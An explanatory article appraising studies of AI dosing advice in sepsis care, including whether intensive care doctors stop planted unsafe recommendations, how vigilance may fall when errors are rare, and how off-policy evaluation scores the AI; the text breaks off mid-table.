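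Showing that advice improves decisions also takes many participants. Sivaraman and colleagues aimed for 250 physicians, which gave them a better than 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.8 or more. For a yes-or-no outcome, that ratio means roughly a rise from 50% to 64% in the share of good decisions. A study of that size could easily miss a rise of five percentage points, even though such a rise would matter a great deal across a health system.

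Testing more doctors on the same errors would show more precisely how often they miss those errors, but little about how often they would miss others. The 76 unsafe trials in the mock ward came from only six patient scenarios, about 13 trials for each. If some planted doses are easier to spot than others, trials on the same scenario are correlated. With a correlation of just 0.1, the design effect is about 2.2, so the 76 trials give about as much information as 35 independent ones, and the upper bound after a perfect record rises to about 8.5%.

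## Do intensive care doctors stop unsafe AI advice?

Intensive care doctors stop most unsafe AI advice, at least when the error is large. In a mock ward that Festor and colleagues ran at Imperial College London, doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe dose recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The experiment probably made errors easier to catch than they would be at work. The 92% reported in the paper's abstract measures something else.

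### From the first dose to the stop question

The 38 participants, 25 men and 13 women, had all worked in an adult ICU within the previous six months. Festor and colleagues recruited them by advertising within one London hospital group and approaching doctors who were easy to reach. Going by the percentages in the article, 21 were seniors, with at least five years in intensive care, and 17 were juniors. Eight had some experience of AI research.

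Each doctor saw six simulated patients with sepsis, four with safe advice and two with unsafe advice, and went through the same steps for every patient:

1. The doctor assessed the patient and chose a fluid rate and a noradrenaline rate for the coming hour.
2. The doctor rated their confidence from 1 to 10 and said whether they wanted a senior or second opinion.
3. The supposed AI's two doses appeared on a screen, with some explanation of how the system had arrived at them.
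4. The doctor rated their agreement with the advice.
5. The doctor chose both doses again, gave a new confidence rating, and said again whether they wanted another opinion.
6. The doctor said whether they would stop the recommendation if the system were about to carry it out automatically.

In one of the two unsafe cases, the researcher playing the nurse then tried to change the doctor's mind. Nobody hurried the doctors at any stage.

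### A woman with leaking heart valves

One of the patients is a 33-year-old woman who used to inject drugs. She came to hospital the night before, short of breath. An ultrasound scan shows that two of her heart valves leak badly and may carry clumps of infected material. Her lungs are congested. She has been on noradrenaline for four hours, and the dose has risen to 0.04 mcg/kg/min. Her heart rate is 107 and her blood pressure is 103/38. Her blood lactate, which rises when tissues go short of oxygen, is more than twice the normal limit.

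In the safe version of the case, the AI recommends 30 ml of fluid an hour and 0.02 mcg/kg/min of noradrenaline, slightly less than she is getting. In the unsafe version, it recommends 278 ml an hour and 0.47 mcg/kg/min, nearly twelve times her current dose. Because her heart valves leak, the extra resistance from so much noradrenaline would send more blood back towards her lungs, and the extra fluid would add to the congestion. The investigators thought she needed less fluid and an urgent opinion from a heart surgeon.

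The danger is harder to see than a short description suggests. In the article, Festor and colleagues call this patient's blood pressure elevated, but the readings in the scenario don't support that. The usual estimate of mean arterial pressure adds a third of the gap between the two readings to the lower one:

$$38 + \frac{103 - 38}{3} \approx 60 \text{ mm Hg}$$

The mean pressure is below the common target of 65 mmHg, so a doctor who looked only at that number would have a reason to give more noradrenaline. To see why a large increase was dangerous, the doctor would have to consider the dose together with the patient's heart valves. A twelvefold increase should still make most doctors suspicious.

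The other five unsafe recommendations are wrong by just as much, but in different ways. Some would give a patient far too much treatment, while others would withdraw it from a patient in shock.

| Patient | Safe advice: fluid (ml/hour), noradrenaline (mcg/kg/min) | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Man of 50, pneumonia, little fluid so far | 900, none | 40, none |
| Woman of 84, urinary infection | 70, 0.09 | 5, 0.75 |
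| Woman of 42, eighth day in hospital with COVID-19, new fever | 50, 0.04 | 100, 0.54 |
| Man of 63, perforated bowel, on 0.34 of noradrenaline | 236, 0.38 | 20, none |
| Woman of 33, infected heart valves | 30, 0.02 | 278, 0.47 |
| Man of 29, flesh-eating infection, on 0.14 of noradrenaline and rising | none, 0.19 | 377, 0.02 |

None of the six would count as hazardous under the four rules in the investigators' earlier safety work (Festor and colleagues, 2022). For example, the 84-year-old's unsafe dose is over the vasopressor limit in those rules, but the limit applied only above a mean pressure of 95, and hers is about 61. In the mock ward, "unsafe" means that specialists judged the advice unsafe for a particular patient, so figures from the two studies describe different kinds of error.

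### How many they stopped

The doctors' answers amount to stopping the AI's advice in about 63 of 76 unsafe trials (83%) and 44 of 152 safe ones (29%). This gap of 54 percentage points is far too large to be chance, even if each doctor's answers counted as only two observations, one for the safe cases and one for the unsafe cases. The doctors could clearly tell gross errors from ordinary advice.

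The rate is less certain than the gap. Festor and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 75% to 91% for the unsafe stop rate, treating every trial as independent. If some planted doses were easier to spot than others, and trials on the same patient had a correlation of just 0.1, the interval would be about 70% to 95%. The published rate of 83% is also an average across all six patients. Doctors could have caught every error about equally often, or they could have nearly always caught five and usually missed the sixth. The second pattern would be much more worrying for a hospital deciding whether to rely on its doctors as a safeguard.

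It is hard to say how many of the 44 stopped safe doses were mistakes. For the man with pneumonia, the safe advice was 900 ml of fluid an hour and no noradrenaline, but the investigators wrote that starting both treatments together would be reasonable. A doctor who preferred that plan might well stop a large fluid dose. However, the briefing had explained that doctors could disagree with a dose without thinking it dangerous enough to stop. Either some doctors ignored that distinction, or they saw danger in nearly three in ten of the doses that the investigators considered acceptable.

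### Where the 92% comes from

In their abstract, Festor and colleagues report that doctors rejected 92% of unsafe advice and 29% of safe advice. The 92% includes recommendations that doctors either stopped or escalated, while the 29% includes only those they stopped. This mismatch makes doctors look better at telling unsafe advice from safe advice than they would if both figures used the same definition.

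A fair comparison would also count safe advice that doctors escalated. Doctors asked for another opinion after 36% of the safe recommendations. The share of safe recommendations that they either stopped or escalated would be 36% if every doctor who stopped safe advice also asked for help, and 65% if none did. The gap between unsafe and safe advice on this combined measure is therefore between 27 and 56 percentage points, compared with the 63 that the abstract implies.

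Festor and colleagues also give a p-value of 0.0823 for the difference between 83% and 92%. The p-value has little meaning because both figures come from the same 76 trials. Adding the escalated cases can only raise the percentage, so there is no difference between groups that could be due to chance.

The 83% stop rate better measures whether doctors recognise unsafe advice. The 92% figure is more relevant to a hospital where a senior doctor is always available and always catches the error. In six of the 76 unsafe trials, the doctor neither stopped the dose nor asked anyone about it, so some unsafe advice got through under either definition.

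### Juniors asked for help more often

Doctors wanted another opinion in 40% of trials before seeing any advice, in 57% after unsafe advice, and in 36% after safe advice. Unsafe advice therefore seems to have made doctors more cautious, as a hospital would want. The drop after safe advice was small and could be due to chance. If it is real, seeing a plausible dose reassures some doctors who would otherwise have called a colleague. That would do no harm when the dose is right, but it could when a plausible dose is wrong.

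The trial's registration, Imperial College London's *Impact and Safety of AI in Decision Making in the ICU*, lists the comparison of junior and senior doctors as an analysis planned in advance. The investigators also planned to compare doctors with positive and negative attitudes to AI. The article reports that previous experience with AI made no difference but gives no result for attitudes.

The table gives the published percentages for juniors and seniors, with the counts that fit them.

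| Response to unsafe advice | Juniors (34 trials) | Seniors (42 trials) | All (76 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 79% (27) | 83% (35) | 83% reported, but 27 + 35 = 62, or 82% |
| Stopped or escalated | 94% (32) | 91% (38) | 92% (70) |

The figures in the first row are inconsistent. If juniors stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations and seniors stopped 83%, the overall rate must lie between the two, and with these numbers of trials it is 81.6%. The reported overall rate of 83% would require one more stop. This discrepancy is in the study's main result, but it doesn't change any conclusion.

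The p-values are less accurate. Festor and colleagues report p = 0.11 for the difference between 79% and 83% and describe a non-significant trend for juniors to stop less. With these counts, the two-sided test they say they used gives about 0.66, which does not indicate a trend. For 94% against 91%, they report 0.12, but the same test gives about 0.56. The article also reports both differences as non-significant, but its p-values wrongly imply that a larger study would probably confirm the pattern. The data are compatible with juniors stopping 22 percentage points fewer unsafe doses than seniors, or 14 points more.

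The difference in asking for help is much larger, at 70% for juniors and 28% for seniors. Doctors who ask once probably tend to ask again, but the difference holds up even if each doctor's six answers are counted as one, with a p-value of about 0.01. Combined, the two figures imply requests in about 47% of trials, while the separate figures are 40% before advice and about 43% after it. Perhaps the comparison between juniors and seniors counts a doctor who asked at either point.

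Festor and colleagues suggest that juniors might need access to senior advice when they use some of these tools. Juniors' frequent requests for help support this, but their stop rate doesn't show that they were worse than seniors at spotting the unsafe doses.

### A refused dose can still change the prescription

A doctor who blocks an overdose still has to prescribe something, and the rejected number may influence the choice. Doctors changed at least one of their two doses in 105 of the 228 trials, or 46%. The average changes were:

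| Advice | Fluid | Noradrenaline |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 80 ml/hour | 0.01 mcg/kg/min |
| Unsafe | 40 ml/hour | 0.08 mcg/kg/min |

Unsafe advice changed doctors' noradrenaline doses eight times as much as safe advice did. A change of 0.08 is large for these patients. It would triple the dose of the woman with leaking valves and is almost as large as the safe dose for the 84-year-old.

These averages include the doctors who accepted the unsafe dose, so they could in principle come entirely from them. The arithmetic makes that unlikely. An average of 0.08 over 76 trials adds up to about 6.1. If doctors who stopped the advice had not moved at all, the 13 or so trials without a stop would have to account for all of it:

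$$\frac{0.08 \times 76}{13} \approx 0.47 \text{ mcg/kg/min per trial}$$

That is more than the full gap between the valve patient's current dose and the overdose on the screen. For two of the other patients, even following the unsafe advice exactly would have changed the noradrenaline dose by much less. To account for the whole change, the doctors who didn't stop the advice would have had to adopt the largest overdoses almost in full. More likely, some doctors who refused the recommended dose still moved part of the way towards it.

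Reconsidering the case probably does not explain the change of 0.08, because the investigators also asked doctors for a second prescription after safe advice, and the noradrenaline dose hardly changed then.

Festor and colleagues also calculated the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance doctors moved towards the recommended dose. Doctors blocked unsafe doses almost three times as often as safe ones, but the weight of advice did not differ significantly between the two. Weights of advice can be unstable, so the lack of a difference is weak evidence. Still, it is a reason not to treat a refusal as proof that the advice had no effect.

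Some of the doctors who changed their doses after unsafe advice seem to have known that they were unsure. For the 84-year-old with a urinary infection, the unsafe advice noticeably shifted noradrenaline doses when all the doctors who saw it were counted, but there was no apparent shift among those who didn't ask for help. Festor and colleagues conclude that the doctors whom unsafe advice influenced most also tended to want a second opinion. That is reassuring if a colleague is free to give one, but only about 13 doctors saw the unsafe advice for any one patient, so the comparison is within a very small group.

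The investigators checked whether doctors whose first dose was far from everyone else's were more willing to accept a strange recommendation. The doctors who missed unsafe advice most often did choose first doses further from the average, but the correlation across the whole group was not statistically significant.

### If only one recommendation in fifty is unsafe

A real system would be wrong far less often than the one in the mock ward, so a smaller share of the advice doctors stopped would be wrong, even if they behaved exactly as they did in the simulation.

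Suppose that 2% of recommendations are unsafe. The figure has some basis: in 2022, Festor and colleagues found that the AI Clinician chose a hazardous action at about 2% of decision points. Those hazards are not the same as the errors in the mock ward, so the number only sets a rough scale. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 20 would be unsafe and 980 safe, and the mock ward's stop rates would give this result:

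| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 17 | 284 | 301 |
| Let through | 3 | 696 | 699 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The doctors reduce the share of unsafe doses among those that go ahead from 2% to about 0.5%. That is a real gain in safety. But only about one stop in 18 blocks an unsafe dose:

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{stopped}) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.83}{0.02 \times 0.83 + 0.98 \times 0.29} \approx 0.055$$

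In the simulation itself, 59% of the doses that doctors stopped were unsafe. The doctors are equally good in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often the advice is wrong.

At these rates, doctors in a 20-bed unit that received advice every hour for every patient would stop about 144 recommendations a day, eight of them for unsafe doses. One or two unsafe doses a day would still get through. The other 136 stops would block safe doses. If those doses are no better than the doctor's own, blocking them only wastes time, but if they are better, patients lose the benefit that justified buying the system.

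Doctors who block nearly three in ten safe doses would probably learn to block fewer. Most stops would turn out to be unnecessary, or could never be judged because nobody knows the right dose. Signal detection theory, a standard model from psychology, can be used to estimate roughly how many more unsafe doses would then get through.

In this model, each recommendation gives the doctor an impression of how wrong it looks. Unsafe doses look more wrong on average than safe ones, but the two groups overlap. The doctor stops anything that looks more wrong than some threshold. If both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the distance between their averages, written $d'$, follows from the two stop rates:

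$$d' = z(0.83) - z(0.29) \approx 0.95 + 0.55 = 1.5$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. Suppose the doctors can still tell safe doses from unsafe ones just as well, but raise their threshold until they stop only 5% of safe doses. The model predicts that they would then stop about 45% of unsafe doses. In 1,000 recommendations, unnecessary stops would fall from 284 to 49, but the number of unsafe doses let through would rise from three to 11.

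The 45% estimate is probably too pessimistic. The calculation uses one threshold for all doctors, which understates how well individual doctors tell doses apart. The planted overdoses may also have been more obvious than they are in the model. It is harder to dispute that doctors who tolerate fewer unnecessary stops will also let more errors through, unless they get better at recognising them.

### Why vigilance may fall when errors are rare

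There is good evidence that people change their threshold in this way. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. The effect also appeared in the labelling experiments in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, even though the investigators announced the proportion of targets before each block, so ignorance of the odds doesn't explain it.

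Experts show the same effect at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of an American hospital over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 images in a session where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers during routine work than in the later session. A mock ward in which a third of the advice is unsafe resembles the later session, because the problem to be detected is common in both.

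*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) tested a situation closer to AI advice, in which the machine's errors were the rare event. Online workers looked for a perfect letter T among similar shapes while a supposed algorithm drew a box around the shape it had picked. The researchers varied its accuracy from 50% to 95%. When it was very accurate, people were less likely to notice its mistakes. They were also much worse at noticing when it had missed a target than when it had boxed the wrong shape. If doctors behave similarly, they would more easily overlook advice that leaves a patient untreated, as with the man with pneumonia, than advice to give a huge dose of noradrenaline.

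Long periods of supervision may also reduce attention. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* summarises research on operators of automated machines that very rarely fail. Operators who mostly watch become complacent and lose track of what the machine is doing. When it does fail, they struggle to find the fault and choose the right response. The doctors in the mock ward saw six recommendations in under an hour, too few for that kind of complacency to develop.

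Most of this research concerns visual search, in which people fail to see something small or faint. The effect on gross errors could be smaller than these experiments suggest, because a doctor is unlikely to overlook a plainly displayed noradrenaline rate of 0.47 the way a radiologist overlooks a faint shadow. But the doctor also has to decide that the number is worth questioning, and a long run of good advice makes that less likely.

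Frequent AI errors don't guarantee that people will be vigilant either. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians and final-year medical students classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI that got steadily worse. It was right 90% of the time in the first ten trials, then 60%, then 50%, and in the last ten it was always wrong. In those last ten, participants overruled it only 58% of the time. The half who had to judge each recording before seeing the AI's answer, much as the mock ward's doctors did, overruled it 52% of the time. Only 12.5% of all participants mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable.

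A recommended dose can be obviously absurd, but a choice between normal and abnormal doesn't show how wrong the advice is. This difference probably explains much of the gap between 58% and the mock ward's 83%. It also suggests that the 83% depends heavily on how extreme the planted doses were.

### Did the experiment make it too easy?

Festor and colleagues argue that their extreme doses were justified because it is difficult to show that a particular dose would cause harm and to recruit many doctors. These are good reasons to begin with gross errors, but they are not evidence that doctors would stop ordinary errors as often.

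The researchers chose the proportion of unsafe advice as a compromise between statistical power and the doctors' trust in the system. But a doctor who saw an extreme recommendation in the second or third case had good reason to be suspicious for the rest of the session. The article doesn't compare each doctor's first unsafe trial with their second, which would be a simple way to look for this effect. With 38 trials on each side, the comparison would reveal only a large difference.

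The stop question is a more serious problem, because nobody on a ward asks a doctor after every recommendation whether it should go ahead. The question invites the doctor to look for a reason to refuse, and refusing has no consequences in a simulation. The first case was always safe, so every doctor had heard the question at least once before seeing an unsafe dose. This problem affects the prescriptions less, because the doctors wrote them before answering the question in each case, and the unsafe advice did influence what they prescribed.

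The briefing may have raised the stop rate too. The investigators told the doctors that the system had done well on past data in several settings but that nobody had yet tested it on new patients. According to the registration, they wanted a system that could plausibly give unsafe advice. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had university students diagnose an invented disease with an AI's help. Students followed fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions when told that it was wrong 20% of the time than when told that it was right 80% of the time. In a later experiment, warned participants still made more errors with the AI than others made without it.

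The mock ward's briefing was milder than that and included praise for the system. It would suit the first weeks of a new product, but doctors would expect more of the system after two years of uneventful use, or if its label showed a regulator's approval. In Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, participants had heard that the AI was 96% accurate, and the researchers suspect that this led some of them to doubt their own judgement instead of the AI's output.

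The mock ward gave doses per hour, an unfamiliar format that might have led doctors to misjudge doses in either direction and may explain some of the safe advice they stopped. On balance, the design probably raised the share of unsafe advice that doctors stopped, because the large errors and the repeated question both made refusal easier.

Festor and colleagues conclude that bedside clinicians appropriately reject the vast majority of unsafe recommendations. It would be closer to the data to say that clinicians reject most gross errors when someone asks them. Elsewhere in the article, they are more cautious. They acknowledge that they did little to counter the biases of convenience sampling, which they considered an acceptable trade-off for recruiting busy doctors, and that one simulation suite in a modern university hospital may not represent other places. They also point out that their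 study leaves out other ways a dosing system can fail, such as a lost connection, a software update, or mislabelled data. With mislabelled data, the system could recommend a dose that suits the data but not the actual patient, and the doctor would have to notice the mismatch.

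## Does AI advice improve treatment decisions in difficult cases?

AI advice has not yet clearly improved doctors' decisions in difficult sepsis cases. In an experiment with 228 physicians, those who saw a single recommended treatment chose the best option in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.1% when physicians decided alone. The difference could be due to chance. In the mock ward, doctors were right to refuse unsafe advice, but in a hard case the advice may be partly right, and doctors often accept one part and change the rest.

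### Ignoring, relying and negotiating

The idea of partial acceptance comes from Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*. They asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat four sepsis patients from American hospital records. Fifteen were attending physicians, and the others were fellows, nurse practitioners or physician assistants. They rebuilt the AI Clinician on newer data and showed its real recommendations for three of the four patients, picking moments when the AI disagreed with what most doctors had done for similar patients.

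The team had expected clinicians either to hand the decision to the AI or to ignore it, as Venkatesh Sivaraman explained in Healthcare in Europe's *Assistance of AI in the decision-making process of clinicians in intensive care* (2023). Only some did:

| Pattern | Clinicians | How they used the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | It changed none of their decisions |
| Negotiate | 12 | They took parts of some recommendations and changed or refused other parts |
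| Consider | 3 | They accepted a recommendation whole or rejected it whole |
| Rely | 2 | They accepted at least part of every recommendation |

Some negotiators followed the advice on one treatment but not the other, some agreed with the treatment but changed the amount, and others changed the timing. One physician didn't object to a small dose of noradrenaline, but would have given fluid first and added the drug if the patient had not responded within a couple of hours. The AI had no influence on half of the negotiators' 36 advised decisions.

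Clinicians matched the AI on both treatments in 33% of decisions without its advice and about 42% with it. Their agreement with the choice that most attending physicians made unaided fell from 63% without advice to 50% with it. Of the 36 advised decisions that differed from this majority choice, only six matched the AI on both treatments. The advice may have moved clinicians away from their usual treatment without moving them all the way to the AI's, and a simple count of agreement would have missed most of this shift. With so few decisions, none of these differences was statistically significant.

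The study had no reference standard, so it can't show whether the negotiated plans were good. A doctor who accepts the fluid and refuses the vasopressor may have kept the better or worse half of the advice. The clinicians also couldn't examine the patient, which is how they would usually settle such a disagreement. Eleven said they would want to do so, for instance by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid was likely to help.

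*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a later think-aloud study, used a newer AI and harder patients. It gave 25 fellows four complex cases and varied what the AI displayed. One patient was a 71-year-old man with heart failure whose breathing was getting worse after several litres of fluid. Every AI display for him mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid by making the body pass more urine. Of the 19 fellows who saw one of these displays, 12 considered a diuretic, and nine of those 12 gave it. One of the six fellows without AI considered it. The comparison group is tiny, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. If the difference is real, advice can influence a decision just by giving the doctor another option to consider, whether or not the doctor thinks of it as following the AI.

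### Scoring the AI on 6,928 past patients

Sivaraman and colleagues then used the same AI in a larger project, published in October 2026. For each patient, the AI finds the 100 most similar moments in other patients' stays and groups them by the treatment the doctors gave. It recommends the treatment after which the smallest share of patients died in hospital. It chooses from 12 options, which combine four choices about fluid (a diuretic, no fluid, up to a litre, or more than a litre) with three about vasopressors (none, one, or several).

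The investigators first wanted to know how good the recommendations were by themselves. Old records show how patients fared under the treatments they received, but not how they would have fared under the AI's. Weighted importance sampling tries to get round this by giving more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the AI would have advised. It works as follows:

1. For each four-hour step, a statistical model estimates how likely doctors were to give the treatment that the patient received.
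2. The investigators assign the AI a probability of giving that same treatment. It is close to 1 if the AI would have recommended it and close to 0 otherwise.
3. They divide the AI's probability by the doctors' and multiply the ratios for all the steps so far. The product is the weight.
4. They score what happened to the patient from that step onwards. Survival to discharge counts as +15 and death as −15, with small adjustments when organ failure improves or worsens.
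5. They average the scores using the weights.

In symbols, with patient $i$ at step $j$:

$$w_{ij} = \prod_{k=0}^{j} \frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(a_{ik}\mid x_{ik})}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_{ik}\mid x_{ik})} \qquad\qquad \hat{V}_{\text{AI}} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,G_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}}$$

Here $x$ is the patient's condition, $a$ is the treatment given, $\pi$ is the probability of giving it, and $G$ is the score from that step onwards, with later rewards discounted. For the doctors' own policy, every ratio is 1, so the formula becomes an ordinary average.

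Two imaginary patients show what the weights do. Suppose that the AI's probability is 0.9 for the treatment it recommends, with the remaining 0.1 split among the other 11 options, or about 0.009 each. Suppose also that doctors had a 0.6 chance of giving each treatment in the record. The first patient's doctors agree with the AI at all three steps, and the patient survives. The second patient's doctors agree twice and then disagree, and the patient dies. Their weights at the last step are:

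$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.6}\right)^3 \approx 3.4 \qquad\qquad \left(\frac{0.9}{0.6}\right)^2 \times \frac{0.009}{0.6} \approx 0.034$$

One disagreement has cut the second patient's weight to a hundredth of the first's, so the second patient's death barely affects the weighted average. That average is about 14.7, nearly the maximum score, while the plain average of the two outcomes is 0.

That is how the method should work, since the second patient's death says little about the AI's policy. But it means that a few patients can determine the whole estimate. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size:

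$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

The two imaginary patients have an effective sample size of 1.02, so they provide about as much information as one patient. Weight can be just as concentrated in real datasets. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues tested a sepsis policy on 3,855 patients and found that on average only 25 had any weight. Those 25 had much shorter stays in intensive care than the others. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment, 44,894 patients had an effective sample size of 94. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), Pei, Bo and colleagues give this concentration of weight as one reason for not training their language model directly on patients'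 outcomes.

The patients who still count in the evaluation may also be unusual. In one of Gottesman and colleagues' tests, a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors seemed to beat all the others, including the doctors' own. The only patients whose records matched it were those who had never needed treatment, and most of them survived. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) warns of the same problem and avoids this kind of evaluation for sepsis. Sivaraman and colleagues took their scoring of outcomes from that paper.

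### A gain that vanishes in hard cases

By this method, the AI's policy scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' across all 6,928 patients (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). A patient surviving instead of dying adds 30 points, so this gain would mean roughly 10 fewer deaths per 100 patients if it came entirely from survival. Discounting would make that number larger. Changes in organ failure can't account for much of the gain, because even an eight-point improvement on the organ failure scale adds only one point.

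That is hard to believe. Large trials of giving less fluid or starting vasopressors earlier found little or no difference in deaths, and the AI mostly recommended what the doctors were already doing, agreeing with them on fluid in 67.6% of steps and on vasopressors in 90.5%. This agreement should make the estimate steadier than the one in Gottesman and colleagues' example. Sivaraman and colleagues also capped the most extreme 0.1% of weights. But they don't report an effective sample size, which Sun and Tang do report for their sepsis models, so it is unclear how many patients the estimate really depends on.

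The AI may also tend to recommend too little treatment, because the sickest patients get the most vasopressors and die most often. In the think-aloud study, some displays presented giving neither fluid nor vasopressors as the best plan for two women with mean arterial pressures of only 57 and 58 mm Hg, and many fellows disagreed.

Sivaraman and colleagues then repeated the calculation for difficult cases, which they defined in four ways:

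| Patients | Number | AI's score minus doctors' (95% interval) | p-value for the difference from all other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6,928 | +2.97 (1.22 to 4.61) | |
| Many kinds of abnormal result | 1,465 | −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) | 0.026 |
| Plausible treatments very different from each other | 2,767 | −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) | 0.026 |
| Four or more plausible treatments | 1,104 | −1.70 (−4.97 to 3.72) | 0.09 |
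| Severe organ failure | 1,819 | +2.37 (−1.28 to 5.37) | 0.94 |

The estimated gain disappears under three of the definitions, and the drop is statistically significant for two of them. The gain remains for the patients with the worst organ failure, so the AI seems to have more trouble with confusing patients than with very sick ones. Every interval includes zero, so none of the results shows that the AI was worse than the doctors in hard cases.

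Some of the drop could come from the method. The AI and the doctors agreed less often in most of these groups. When there were four or more plausible treatments, for example, they agreed on vasopressors in 74.6% of steps instead of 90.5%. With more disagreement, fewer patients carry much weight in the estimates, so the estimates are probably least reliable for the cases that matter most here. Doctors most need advice when the AI would choose differently, but *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), a reply to critics by the AI Clinician's developers, acknowledges that little can be inferred from those situations, whether the AI or the doctors were right.

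### Six hard cases and three kinds of advice

The experiment with 228 physicians tested what happens when doctors see this advice. It used six patients, including the four from the think-aloud study. Besides the man with heart failure, they included a woman with cirrhosis who had stopped making urine and a man with advanced cancer who wanted aggressive treatment so that he could go home to his family. Each physician decided on four to six of them, one without advice, and saw one of three displays for the rest:

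- **Recommended treatment** showed the single option with the lowest estimated mortality.
- **Options to consider** showed the two or three options with the lowest estimated mortality, always including the recommended treatment.
- **Options to avoid** showed the one to three options with the highest estimated mortality.

The investigators thought the two less prescriptive displays might protect physicians from bad advice by leaving more of the reasoning to them. The main measure was the share of decisions that the panel of five sepsis experts judged optimal.

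The cases were hard even for experienced physicians. About 92% of the physicians had worked in intensive care for at least five years, and 78% called themselves experts in treating sepsis. Without advice, they missed the optimal treatments more than half the time and chose nearly eight different treatments per patient on average. The panel also had difficulty, and had to discuss 28 of the 88 treatment options because its members' scores differed by more than three points on a seven-point scale.

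| Advice | Optimal decisions | If physicians had always followed the advice | Odds ratio against no advice (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | | | |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% | 1.69 (1.10 to 2.58) | 0.077 |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% | 1.08 (0.72 to 1.63) | 0.98 |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% | 0.81 (0.54 to 1.22) | 0.74 |

None of the three kinds of advice led to significantly better or worse decisions than no advice. The recommended treatment came closest to a significant difference. Its confidence interval excludes 1, which would normally indicate significance, but the p-value, unlike the interval, is adjusted for the number of comparisons.

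Physicians who saw a recommended treatment did better than those who saw options to avoid (p = 0.002), which was the only significant difference. Part of this gap may come from the warnings making decisions worse, so the result doesn't show that the recommendation helped.

The preregistered analysis gave weaker results. It used the panel's full seven-point scores, which the investigators replaced with the share of optimal decisions because that is easier to interpret. On the full scores, the recommended treatment only just beat the options to avoid (p = 0.049), and its odds ratio against no advice fell from 1.69 to 1.22. One supplementary analysis, which counted any "good enough" treatment as a success and adjusted for the quality of the advice, did show a significant advantage over no advice. But the investigators analysed the same decisions in several ways, so one favourable result is not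 strong evidence.

In their abstract, Sivaraman and colleagues compare the 56.3% with the 31.8% that physicians would have reached by always following the recommendation, and conclude that the physicians "overcame poor advice". This is true, but physicians without any advice were already 15 points above the 31.8%, so most of the gap has nothing to do with the AI. The advice can account for at most the other nine points, which could be due to chance.

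### Did doctors turn poor advice into good decisions?

Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that physicians used the poor recommendations as a starting point and adjusted them into better plans. They call this "advice adaptation", which resembles the negotiation in the 2023 study. They looked for it by placing the treatments on a grid, with fluid on one axis and vasopressors on the other. A decision could match the AI's plan, be adjacent to it (the same in one treatment and one step away in the other), or be elsewhere on the grid.

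One of the six patients, whom the investigators call Margaret Kim, is a 63-year-old with sepsis from a kidney infection. She has had a litre of fluid. Her blood pressure is low, at 71/53, and she is slightly short of breath, with faint crackling sounds in her lungs. More fluid might raise her blood pressure but could make her breathing worse. Her laboratory results haven't come back.

The physicians had an option that the AI didn't. They could give fluid and start a vasopressor only if her blood pressure failed to respond. Among physicians who saw a recommended treatment, this conditional choice was 24 percentage points more common than among those who decided alone. The AI could not have recommended it, but it was adjacent to what the AI did recommend. That means the AI must have advised the same amount of fluid, with either no vasopressor or one straight away. If it advised up to a litre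 of fluid and no vasopressor, her grid would look like this:

| | Diuretic | No fluid | Up to 1 litre | More than 1 litre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor | Elsewhere | Adjacent | AI's plan | Adjacent |
| Vasopressor only if fluid fails | | | Adjacent | Elsewhere |
| One vasopressor now | Elsewhere | Elsewhere | Elsewhere | Elsewhere |
| Several vasopressors now | Elsewhere | Elsewhere | Elsewhere | Elsewhere |

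A physician might well read the AI's plan, agree about the fluid, worry about the blood pressure and settle on the conditional plan. This also fits the experiment as a whole, in which physicians tended to accept the AI's fluid plan and change its vasopressor plan. But there were only about 38 unaided decisions for each patient, so the margin of error on the 24 points is roughly 20 points either way. Sivaraman and colleagues also chose this case as an illustration, so it is probably one of the clearer ones.

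Across all six patients, the evidence for adaptation is thinner than the abstract implies. The share of decisions that matched the AI's plan exactly rose from 8.0% without advice to 26.8% with it, a clear increase. The share of adjacent decisions stayed the same, at 33.3% and 33.2%. Adaptation only appears when the investigators separate good advice from poor:

| Quality of the recommendation | Adjacent decisions without advice | Adjacent decisions with advice | p-value |
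|---|---|---|---|
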